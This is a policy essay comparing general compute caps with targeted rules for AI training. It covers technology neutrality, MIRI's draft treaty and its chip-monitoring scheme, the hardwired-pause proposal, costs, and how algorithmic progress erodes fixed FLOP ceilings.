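# Combining general compute limits with targeted rules in AI governance

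## General and targeted rules, and how to judge them

A government that wants to hold back the riskiest AI development can set a general limit, which forbids any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing, whoever carries it out and for whatever purpose. Or it can adopt a targeted rule, which forbids a particular training method, such as reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Inspectors enforcing a general limit need to measure how much computing a developer did. Under a targeted rule, they need to know what the computing was for, and courts need a definition of reinforcement learning that engineers cannot evade.

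A general compute limit restricts the amount of computing power going into AI, whatever the algorithm or purpose. A targeted rule deals with one named technology, research area, capability or safety mechanism. It can also require action, such as building a particular safety mechanism into every model. States can write either kind of rule into domestic law or agree on it with one another. No binding cap on training compute appears to be in force anywhere, so the evidence on how one would work is indirect and comes from existing AI laws, draft agreements, measurements of AI progress, climate economics and older treaties.

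In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large body of data or tasks. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The computation in both is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second will perform 10^25 FLOP in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that reduces the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability.

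A compute rule can take three forms. A per-run ceiling bans any single training run above a set number of FLOP. An aggregate cap limits the total compute that a firm, a country or the world uses over a period, however that total is divided among runs. A trigger threshold starts duties such as reporting or testing when compute exceeds a set level, but doesn't ban anything. The European Union's AI Act sets a trigger threshold at 10^25 FLOP, as Ojanen explains in *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025).

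### Technology neutrality

Lawyers argued about general and specific rules for telephone networks and electronic contracts long before they argued about them for AI. The principle at issue is technology neutrality, which holds that a law should govern what people do with technology and the consequences, without favouring one technical means over another. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) says its *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), a template for legislation, was the first legislative text to adopt the principle. It was meant to give electronic documents the same legal standing as paper ones, and the commission wanted rules that could accommodate later inventions without further legislation.

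European telecoms law arrived at the same idea in a different way. Telephone lines, cable and mobile networks each used to have their own set of rules, as Maxwell and Bourreau recount in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015). Digital technology then allowed companies to deliver the same service over any of these networks. Kamecke and Körber write in *Technological Neutrality in the EC Regulatory Framework for Electronic Communications* (2008) that this raised the fear that separate rules for each network would rebuild the barriers to competition that regulation was meant to remove. The European Commission set out neutrality as a principle in its 1999 communications review, and the European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) gave it a legal definition. Under recital 18, a neutral regulation "neither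 imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology. The same recital permits proportionate steps to promote specific services, such as digital television. In 2009 European lawmakers extended the principle to spectrum licences, so that in theory an operator with an old 2G licence could run a 4G network on the same frequencies.

The usual argument for neutrality is that a law that names no technology should need fewer amendments when the technology changes. A second is that two companies offering the same service should face the same principles, whether the signal travels through copper or optical fibre. A third is that neutrality leaves companies free to innovate, which Maxwell and Bourreau explain with a distinction from American regulatory theory. A performance standard prescribes a result, such as a maximum level of radio interference, and lets each company decide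 how to meet it. A design standard prescribes the equipment, and so fixes the regulator's choice of technology in law. Ojanen's example of a neutral instrument is emissions trading, which rewards lower carbon emissions without specifying how to achieve them.

Rules that are not neutral between techniques can lead companies to switch to an unregulated one, as happened in plant breeding. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe European legislation aimed at crops altered by recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to induce random genetic changes, and obtained the commercial traits they wanted. According to the paper, the resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. The legal scholar Dan Burk calls such workarounds "perverse innovations".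 AI developers could respond the same way to any ban on a single training method if a substitute exists.

The principle of technology neutrality has long had critics. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, analysed it as one of the prevalent one-liners of technology policy, and Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, pointed out that its supporters used the term in different senses. Kamecke and Körber, who support the principle, worried that it was becoming an "empty formula" and possibly a "Trojan Horse" for more regulation. They objected to the Commission's deletion of the word "metallic" from its definition of a market for local lines. The new wording looked more neutral, but the old word had tied the definition to a particular bottleneck, the inherited copper network, and to the historical reason for regulating it. Without the word, the definition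 also covered services for which nobody had yet made the case for regulation.

Vague wording also has practical drawbacks. Maxwell and Bourreau report complaints from established European operators that uncertainty about access rules for new fibre networks was delaying investment decisions. Ojanen objects on democratic grounds that someone has to fill in the detail of general wording, and under the AI Act much of that work falls to unelected, industry-driven standards bodies. He cites Paul Ohm's argument that laws naming a technology have a hidden merit here, because parliaments have to revisit the issue when those laws go out of date.

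The objection most relevant to AI concerns verification. Performance standards can cost the regulator more to check than design standards, and Maxwell and Bourreau accept that they may be the wrong choice where checking is difficult and the danger is high, as with nuclear power plants. The ideal neutral rule for AI would presumably forbid systems capable of some specified harm, which would require measuring that capability. Wang and colleagues argue that current evaluations of general-purpose AI (models that people can adapt to many tasks) are unreliable for this, because the same model can behave very differently after fine-tuning (additional training for a particular use) or under a different prompt. This problem makes a count of FLOP more attractive, despite its faults.

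### Is a compute limit neutral?

A general compute limit is arguably neutral under the wording of the 2002 directive, because it doesn't require a particular algorithm or name a product. The same limit applies to a drug-discovery model and a chatbot.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless do not count compute thresholds as neutral regulation, which in their scheme governs activities and consequences. They class a compute threshold as a technical proxy, a measurable property of the system that stands in for the harm the regulator cares about. They expect such proxies to become outdated, and cite systems that reached leading capabilities with far less compute. They also expect a threshold to miss some harmful systems and catch some harmless ones, since a misinformation bot can need few resources and a climate model many. In their view, large scale reflects prevailing design practice and is not what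 makes a system general-purpose. A rule written in FLOP therefore depends on an assumption about how people build AI today.

The same dispute arose over the AI Act, whose original draft regulated uses of AI. When negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones above the FLOP threshold, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act was supposed to regulate applications of AI "and not the technology as such", and industry groups made a similar complaint. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had earlier accused the Act of breaching neutrality for nearly the opposite reason. It argued that the Act's definition of AI covered too many kinds of system and that only uninterpretable machine learning needed attention. Ojanen remarks that this is a request for a technology-specific law.

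Ojanen concedes that the threshold partly violates neutrality, because it treats one subset of AI more strictly. He defends it on the grounds that larger models can show capabilities that nobody programmed or predicted. The risk is therefore unevenly spread across technologies, and a law confined to intended uses would have been badly out of date once general-purpose models arrived. His evidence, a reading of the Act and eight related policy documents, supports the claim that the special provisions widened the law's reach on paper, but it does not show that they reduce risk.

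Kamecke and Körber argue that a policy's neutrality can't be judged from its wording alone and that its economic effects must be examined. They were writing about telecoms, so applying their test to AI is an inference. A binding compute cap would fall hardest on methods that need the most computing and give an advantage to those that need less, so by this test it discriminates. But they also treat the ban on discrimination as relative, and accept that goals such as public security can justify a departure from it. A compute limit is therefore neutral between algorithms and purposes but not between inputs. It is more like a cap on fuel than a cap on emissions, and its merit depends on how closely the amount of computing tracks the harm.

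### Three conditions for technology-specific rules

Wang and colleagues do not reject technical proxies outright. They grant that a compute threshold is easier to verify than most alternatives, applies in the same way to every developer, and allows a regulator to act before anyone has deployed a harmful system. They would keep such rules as a last resort, for cases that meet all three of these conditions:

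1. Technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the existence and configuration of the technology.
3. The benefits of the specific rule outweigh its potential harms.

The paper's example for the first condition is nuclear safety, where contamination is too severe and irreversible for regulators to wait until the harm appears. Its example for the second is sexual images of real people generated without their consent. The harm is well documented and the technology produces these images cheaply and at scale, so requiring filters in image generators could make sense alongside criminal penalties. Facial recognition illustrates the third, since advocates of a ban hold that the technology's dangers far outweigh its uses in security. The paper adds that any such rule needs a built-in procedure for revision.

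The conditions apply to targeted rules as much as to compute limits, because both regulate the technology before any harm occurs. They are also harder to satisfy together than they look. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be evidence-based, yet they observe that catastrophic harms often have little or no historical data behind them, which makes a precise probability nearly impossible to assign. These are also the harms that most invite preventive rules. A narrow targeted rule may meet the second condition more easily because it specifies how the harm is expected to occur, while a compute limit relies on a looser link between size and danger.

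### Coverage and cost

A rule is better judged by its coverage and its burden than by whether it is labelled "neutral". Coverage is the share of dangerous activity that the rule reaches, counted over both activities and countries. Burden is the expense of compliance and verification, the intrusion into laboratories and data centres, and the benefits of AI that people forgo. False positives, where the rule catches harmless activity, add to the burden, and false negatives, where it misses dangerous activity, lower coverage.

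In an invented example, developers around the world plan 100 training runs in a year, 20 of which would produce a dangerous system. States that have joined an agreement host 16 of those 20. In those states, a per-run compute ceiling would stop 12 dangerous runs and 10 harmless ones, while a ban on one training method would stop 8 dangerous runs and 1 harmless one.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped | Coverage | False negatives | False positives |
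|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run ceiling | 12 of 20 | 60% | 8 | 10 |
| Ban on one method | 8 of 20 | 40% | 12 | 1 |

Of the eight dangerous runs the ceiling misses, four take place in countries outside the agreement, and four take place inside it but fall below the ceiling. A lower ceiling could catch the second four, but it would produce more false positives and would not catch the first four. The two rules can also cover the same runs, so their combined coverage can be less than the 100% obtained by adding their separate figures. If six of the eight dangerous runs that use the banned method also exceed the ceiling, the two rules together stop 14 runs, or 70%.

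These figures measure coverage before developers respond to the rule, and an accurate estimate has to include their response. If five of the eight developers whose dangerous runs fell under the method ban switch to an equally dangerous method, as the seed producers did, the ban's coverage drops from 40% to 15%.

The two errors need not be equally harmful. Maxwell and Bourreau draw on the view in competition-law scholarship that, in fast-moving markets, a mistaken intervention usually does more harm than a mistaken failure to intervene, because the market often corrects the harm on its own. That reasoning depends on the harm being correctable later. Wang and colleagues note that remedies after the fact may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage, and in those cases failing to intervene is plausibly the worse error. In the example, the ceiling stops four more dangerous runs than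 the method ban, but also nine more harmless ones. Leaving aside compliance, verification and intrusion, the ceiling is better only if missing a dangerous run does more than 2.25 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one.

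## How a general compute limit works

In practice, a ceiling stops only the runs that inspectors can find and measure, although the invented example above assumed that it stops every run over the limit in the countries that join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with one of the most detailed plans for enforcing a ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want governments to halt progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

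Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would run the inspections and could propose changes to the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. No government has adopted the plan. Its authors say the political will for it does not exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

### Choosing what to count and where to stop

Scher and colleagues use the number of training operations as a stand-in for a model's abilities, which nobody can confidently predict before training. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers (FP16) or with less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8), which they process faster. Their draft counts the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the total by switching formats.

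The draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. It separately bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10^23 FLOP, including any new training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and openly released the weights (the internal numbers) of many of them. A treaty can't recall copies already released, but it could stop people from making large improvements to them.

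The main ceiling was already below the compute used for leading models when it was proposed. The proposal puts DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. It argues for caution because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than today's. The monitoring line is set at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and because models of that size had so far appeared harmless.

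The draft would also let the technical body authorise runs above the ceiling for self-driving vehicles, medical technology or safety evaluations. The ban would then block less useful work, but officials would have to judge what a run is for, which a limit based only on FLOP was meant to avoid.

### Why the chips need a limit too

Inspectors can't count operations on computers they don't know about, so the draft requires every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as a unit for comparing other hardware. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

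The authors chose 16 with the FLOP limits in mind. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FP16 operations per second, and about twice as many in FP8. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so the authors assume FP8 at 50 percent utilisation, and the halving cancels the doubling. Sixteen chips then sustain about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second. Dividing each limit by that speed gives:

- 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins
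- 73 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training
- 2 years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit on training

The hardware limit and the FLOP limit each make up for a weakness in the other. Nobody counts operations outside the declared facilities, but the largest legal cluster there would need two years to break the main ban. A large declared data centre could break it within hours, so inspectors have to check what its chips are doing against the FLOP limit. The hardware limit protects the post-training ban less well, because the largest legal cluster could break that ban in 73 days. Scher and colleagues accept that the 16-chip line might have to fall to eight, which would double the time a legal cluster would need to break either ban.

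Someone could also try to evade the limit by linking several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on one job. It also limits total chip memory and requires governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales. The draft would also restrict research on training across scattered sites, because progress in that research would make this kind of evasion easier.

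### Finding the chips

Governments would have 120 days to locate their large clusters, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide chips by claiming to have scrapped them. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

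Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 chips are easy for governments to find, and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar view in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of ways to enforce AI agreements. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

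They support this with a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This evidence is thin, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of open sources. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site is harder to find when its owner is trying to hide it. The paper does not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

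Sales records can help identify who owns AI chips, although knowing the owner doesn't reveal where a chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

Extending MIRI's assumptions to larger clusters shows how much damage a missed site could do. The times below are calculated assuming the chips work together without losing efficiency.

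| H100s in hidden cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite could therefore exceed MIRI's compute limit in little more than a day. To find sites with between 16 and 10,000 chips, the draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews, financial records and surprise inspections.

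Newly made chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also describes tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop at any factory they could not monitor. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but Scher and colleagues do not think this is enough by itself, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

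### Checking what the chips do

The draft allows people to keep using existing AI models, so most chips in declared facilities would keep running. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so slow cables between chips can make large training runs impractical without stopping inference. Inspectors could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, and could rerun declared jobs to check whether the operator had described them truthfully. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

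A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and both would have to approve it in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

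Controls built into the chips might eventually make resident inspectors unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable state. Koopmanschap and Barten are still fairly optimistic about declared facilities, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building. Shutting down a site this way requires knowing where it is.

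Inference is harder to police than training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously seem enough to advance the creation of superintelligence much. They warned that checking for inference that does advance it would be much harder than checking for new training, and might become impossible if AI kept improving. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, says existing models already speed up the development of their successors significantly. If that is right, inspectors who only distinguish training from inference will miss part of the danger.

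### Responding to a breach

A government that discovered an illegal run would have to stop and report it. If a state refused to comply, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Chips would be easier to disable if they were kept in a few known facilities.

Such a response works only if there is time for it. A "breakout" is an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a breakout might take a decade or more, because whoever attempted it would have to rebuild the industry first. The draft keeps the chips and accepts a shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI.

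The warning time may also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a verified pause as a game in which the available compute keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can reach the frozen frontier faster. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable until almost the 32nd month, while doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start. These results depend on assumed payoffs, so the exact month deserves little weight. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a per-run ceiling needs some limit on hardware growth. MIRI's draft would let the coalition's leaders cap annual chip production but would not require them to.

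### Why proposed ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four: MIRI's draft, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025) and a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025). The table gives the thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. Speed limits are in FLOP per second, and 16 H100s are equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

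| Proposal | Training licensed or monitored above | Training banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 16 H100s | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

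Some of the gap comes from how the proposals use licences. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would require a licence for training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, the level at which Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training. A regulator who refused most licences could make the first two proposals almost as strict as a ban at 10^25, so their 10^27 figure overstates how permissive they are.

Judging by the numbers, the ceilings also seem to serve different aims. A limit of 10^24 would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, while a limit of 10^27 would allow models trained with more than 300 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used. *AI breakout time* argues for a low ceiling because, if each generation of AI helps to build the next, a pause at a higher level leaves a violator with a shorter and faster route to dangerous capabilities.

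A high compute ceiling is easier to enforce than a low one. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours but would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27. Inspectors enforcing the higher limit could therefore concentrate on very large sites, which are the ones they can find. But a higher ceiling also allows more powerful models, so negotiators have to choose between easier verification and a stricter limit.

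### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which would act mainly on the supply of chips. For about ten years, it would halt production of chips capable of training frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, described the plan to Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

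An inference-only chip would restrict certain operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only approved models. The most rigid version builds a particular model's weights into the circuit. At least one such chip exists, the Taalas HC1, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) credits it with ten times the performance of a GPU, the usual kind of AI chip. Demand for these chips is limited because frontier models go out of date quickly. A pause on new models would make these chips more attractive, as Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an opinion article that Mint carried in English.

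The hardwired pause resembles an aggregate cap more than a per-run ceiling, because it limits the world's total capacity for training. Its main advantage would come once inference-only chips had replaced the old ones, because inspectors would no longer have to work out whether a busy data centre was training or running a model. Until then, governments would need much the same chip register and checks on how chips are used as in MIRI's draft.

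Fithian argues that the scale of frontier training makes these checks manageable. By his estimate, OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A cheat would have to divert that many chips from their declared work without anyone noticing. He adds that AI chips leave long paper trails, partly because companies claim tax deductions for them. This argument is good for advances beyond the current frontier but weaker for smaller runs. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

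They also worry that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The pause could also turn the developers of approved models into privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. They think a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. For researchers who still needed training-capable chips, they suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" where the work would be open to inspection.

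### What a ceiling costs

The biggest drawback of a general compute limit is probably that it also keeps developers from building harmless models, and nobody can say what medicines or discoveries would have come from them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss but accept it because they put the risk of human extinction from superintelligence at at least around 10 percent. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably reject that tradeoff.

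Investors would also lose money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of AI, cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A cap would not make all that hardware worthless, since it could still run existing models. The L.A. Times reported in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that Nvidia's shares fell 3 percent and Intel's 6 percent in September 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown. In the same article, an analyst at SemiAnalysis predicted that the companies' growth would not slow materially, because current models would keep serving customers. The share prices are weak evidence about the effect of a compute cap, because investors were reacting to calls for a slowdown in general.

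Monitoring requires staff and equipment, and developers would have to show foreign inspectors their code and data, which can include trade secrets and medical records. The draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the training site and requires a log of who has seen what. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits and more automated checks. That would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but foreign inspectors would have less physical access to some facilities in the states most able to cheat.

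A general compute limit would concentrate power in both governments and the market. Officials would know where every large cluster was, approve medium-sized training runs and keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues recognise that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is convincing only if superintelligence is likely to be built without an agreement.

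A compute ceiling could protect today's leading AI companies. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and money. The worry applies with some force to MIRI's draft, though Frosst was not discussing a compute treaty. Companies could keep selling models they had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, and no newcomer could train a model to match them.

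### The case against a cap

Opponents who accept that AI is dangerous can still argue that a cap would restrain the wrong people. The countries and companies that accept inspection bear all these burdens, while those that refuse or cheat carry on. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. A cap could then give the lead to a less cautious developer.

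One reply is that developers who are behind depend on the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. It also notes that each step up in capability multiplies the compute required, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than one might expect. It concludes that restricting inputs such as compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. This is a stronger argument for slowing down than for a fixed ceiling. A country that stops at 10^24 FLOP will eventually fall behind a rival that doesn't stop, which is why Scher and colleagues insist on bringing in China and then enforcing the limit worldwide.

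Cheating by countries inside the agreement is a harder problem, and how serious it is depends on its scale. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling in a day, but with current methods the resulting model would probably be weaker than many that people can already download. Going by Fithian's estimate, the same cluster would need three to five years to repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra, about ten times as long as OpenAI took. Inspectors would have that long to find it. A compute limit can therefore still work if some small runs go undetected, as long as small runs can't produce dangerous systems, but that becomes less true each year as training methods improve.

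## Why a fixed compute limit covers less over time

A limit set in FLOP stays fixed, while better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Researchers account for these improvements by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, a run of 10^24 FLOP can achieve what previously took 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, larger investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, which multiply to 11.25. A per-run ceiling stops better chips and larger investment from enlarging a run, but it doesn't limit improvements in algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at the same speed, developers at the ceiling would still make progress, but they would need about 2.2 years to gain what they now gain in one.

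The same arithmetic shows how long a ceiling lasts. Suppose that a dangerous capability takes D FLOP to train today, the ceiling is C, and efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years the capability takes D/g^t FLOP. It fits under the ceiling when that amount has fallen to C, which happens at

t = ln(D/C) / ln(g)

Let D be 10^26 FLOP, an amount that the largest training runs have now likely exceeded, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Let C be 10^24, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The ceiling then stops excluding the capability after:

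- 4.2 years if g is 3
- 2.6 years if g is 6
- 1.1 years if g is 60

Nobody knows the true value of D. If it were ten times higher, the ceiling would last 2.1 years longer at g = 3, but less than seven months at g = 60.

### How fast methods improve

The factor of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a broad body of text before developers refine it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they found the compute required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3. The estimate is best read as a historical one, because it ends in 2023 and leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

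Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to extend the record. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. So the team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

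where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year of better methods therefore saves a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k, because each family contains only four models. Taken separately, the families give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

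The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher of MIRI instead estimates how quickly followers catch up once someone has reached a capability. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a widely used index and, for each score level, drew a line through the models that set a new low for training compute. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gave 57, which Scher rounded to 60. Scher's own guess is 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

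Individual trend lines in Scher's full post range from a factor of about 2 to about 30,000 a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less estimated compute, and Scher accepts that a week of research did not produce that saving. A critic in the comments argued that the result depended entirely on Grok 3 and one Llama model. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and a median of 16. The critic then withdrew the claim but still thought the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests.

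A simpler comparison in the post also suggests a high rate of progress. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

These estimates differ partly because followers have advantages that leaders lack. Followers know that the capability is possible, and they can train on the leading model's output, a technique called distillation. Scher counts models that benefited from distillation. Ho and Denain's team excluded the distilled models that they could identify, because they wanted to relate capability to the compute in the final training run. Scher's estimate also includes gains from post-training.

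Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of algorithmic progress, all roughly a factor of 3 to 4 a year, and finds that two concern training while the third concerns the price of running a model. The third is of little use for assessing a limit on training compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reviews the published estimates and concludes that training becomes about 10 times more compute-efficient each year, counting all stages of training, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50 times. Its author, Anson Ho, treats this estimate as tentative.

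| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | Years the 10^24 ceiling lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, a personal judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

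The range in the first row comes from Epoch AI's review, which used updated data and found a wider interval than the original paper.

The right value of g depends on whether the dangerous capability exists when the ceiling takes effect. If a company has already trained a model with that capability, others can copy its methods and learn from its output, so the catch-up rate is the better estimate of g. If nobody has, there is no such model to distil. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't give access to a higher one. A ceiling that takes effect before anyone trains such a model should therefore last longer than the factor of 60 suggests.

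### Whether the gains depend on scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to reproduce the earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, reduced compute by a factor of less than 10.

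Most of the missing gains appeared in larger training runs. Experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the results give a 3,360-fold total gain. The move to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data together account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

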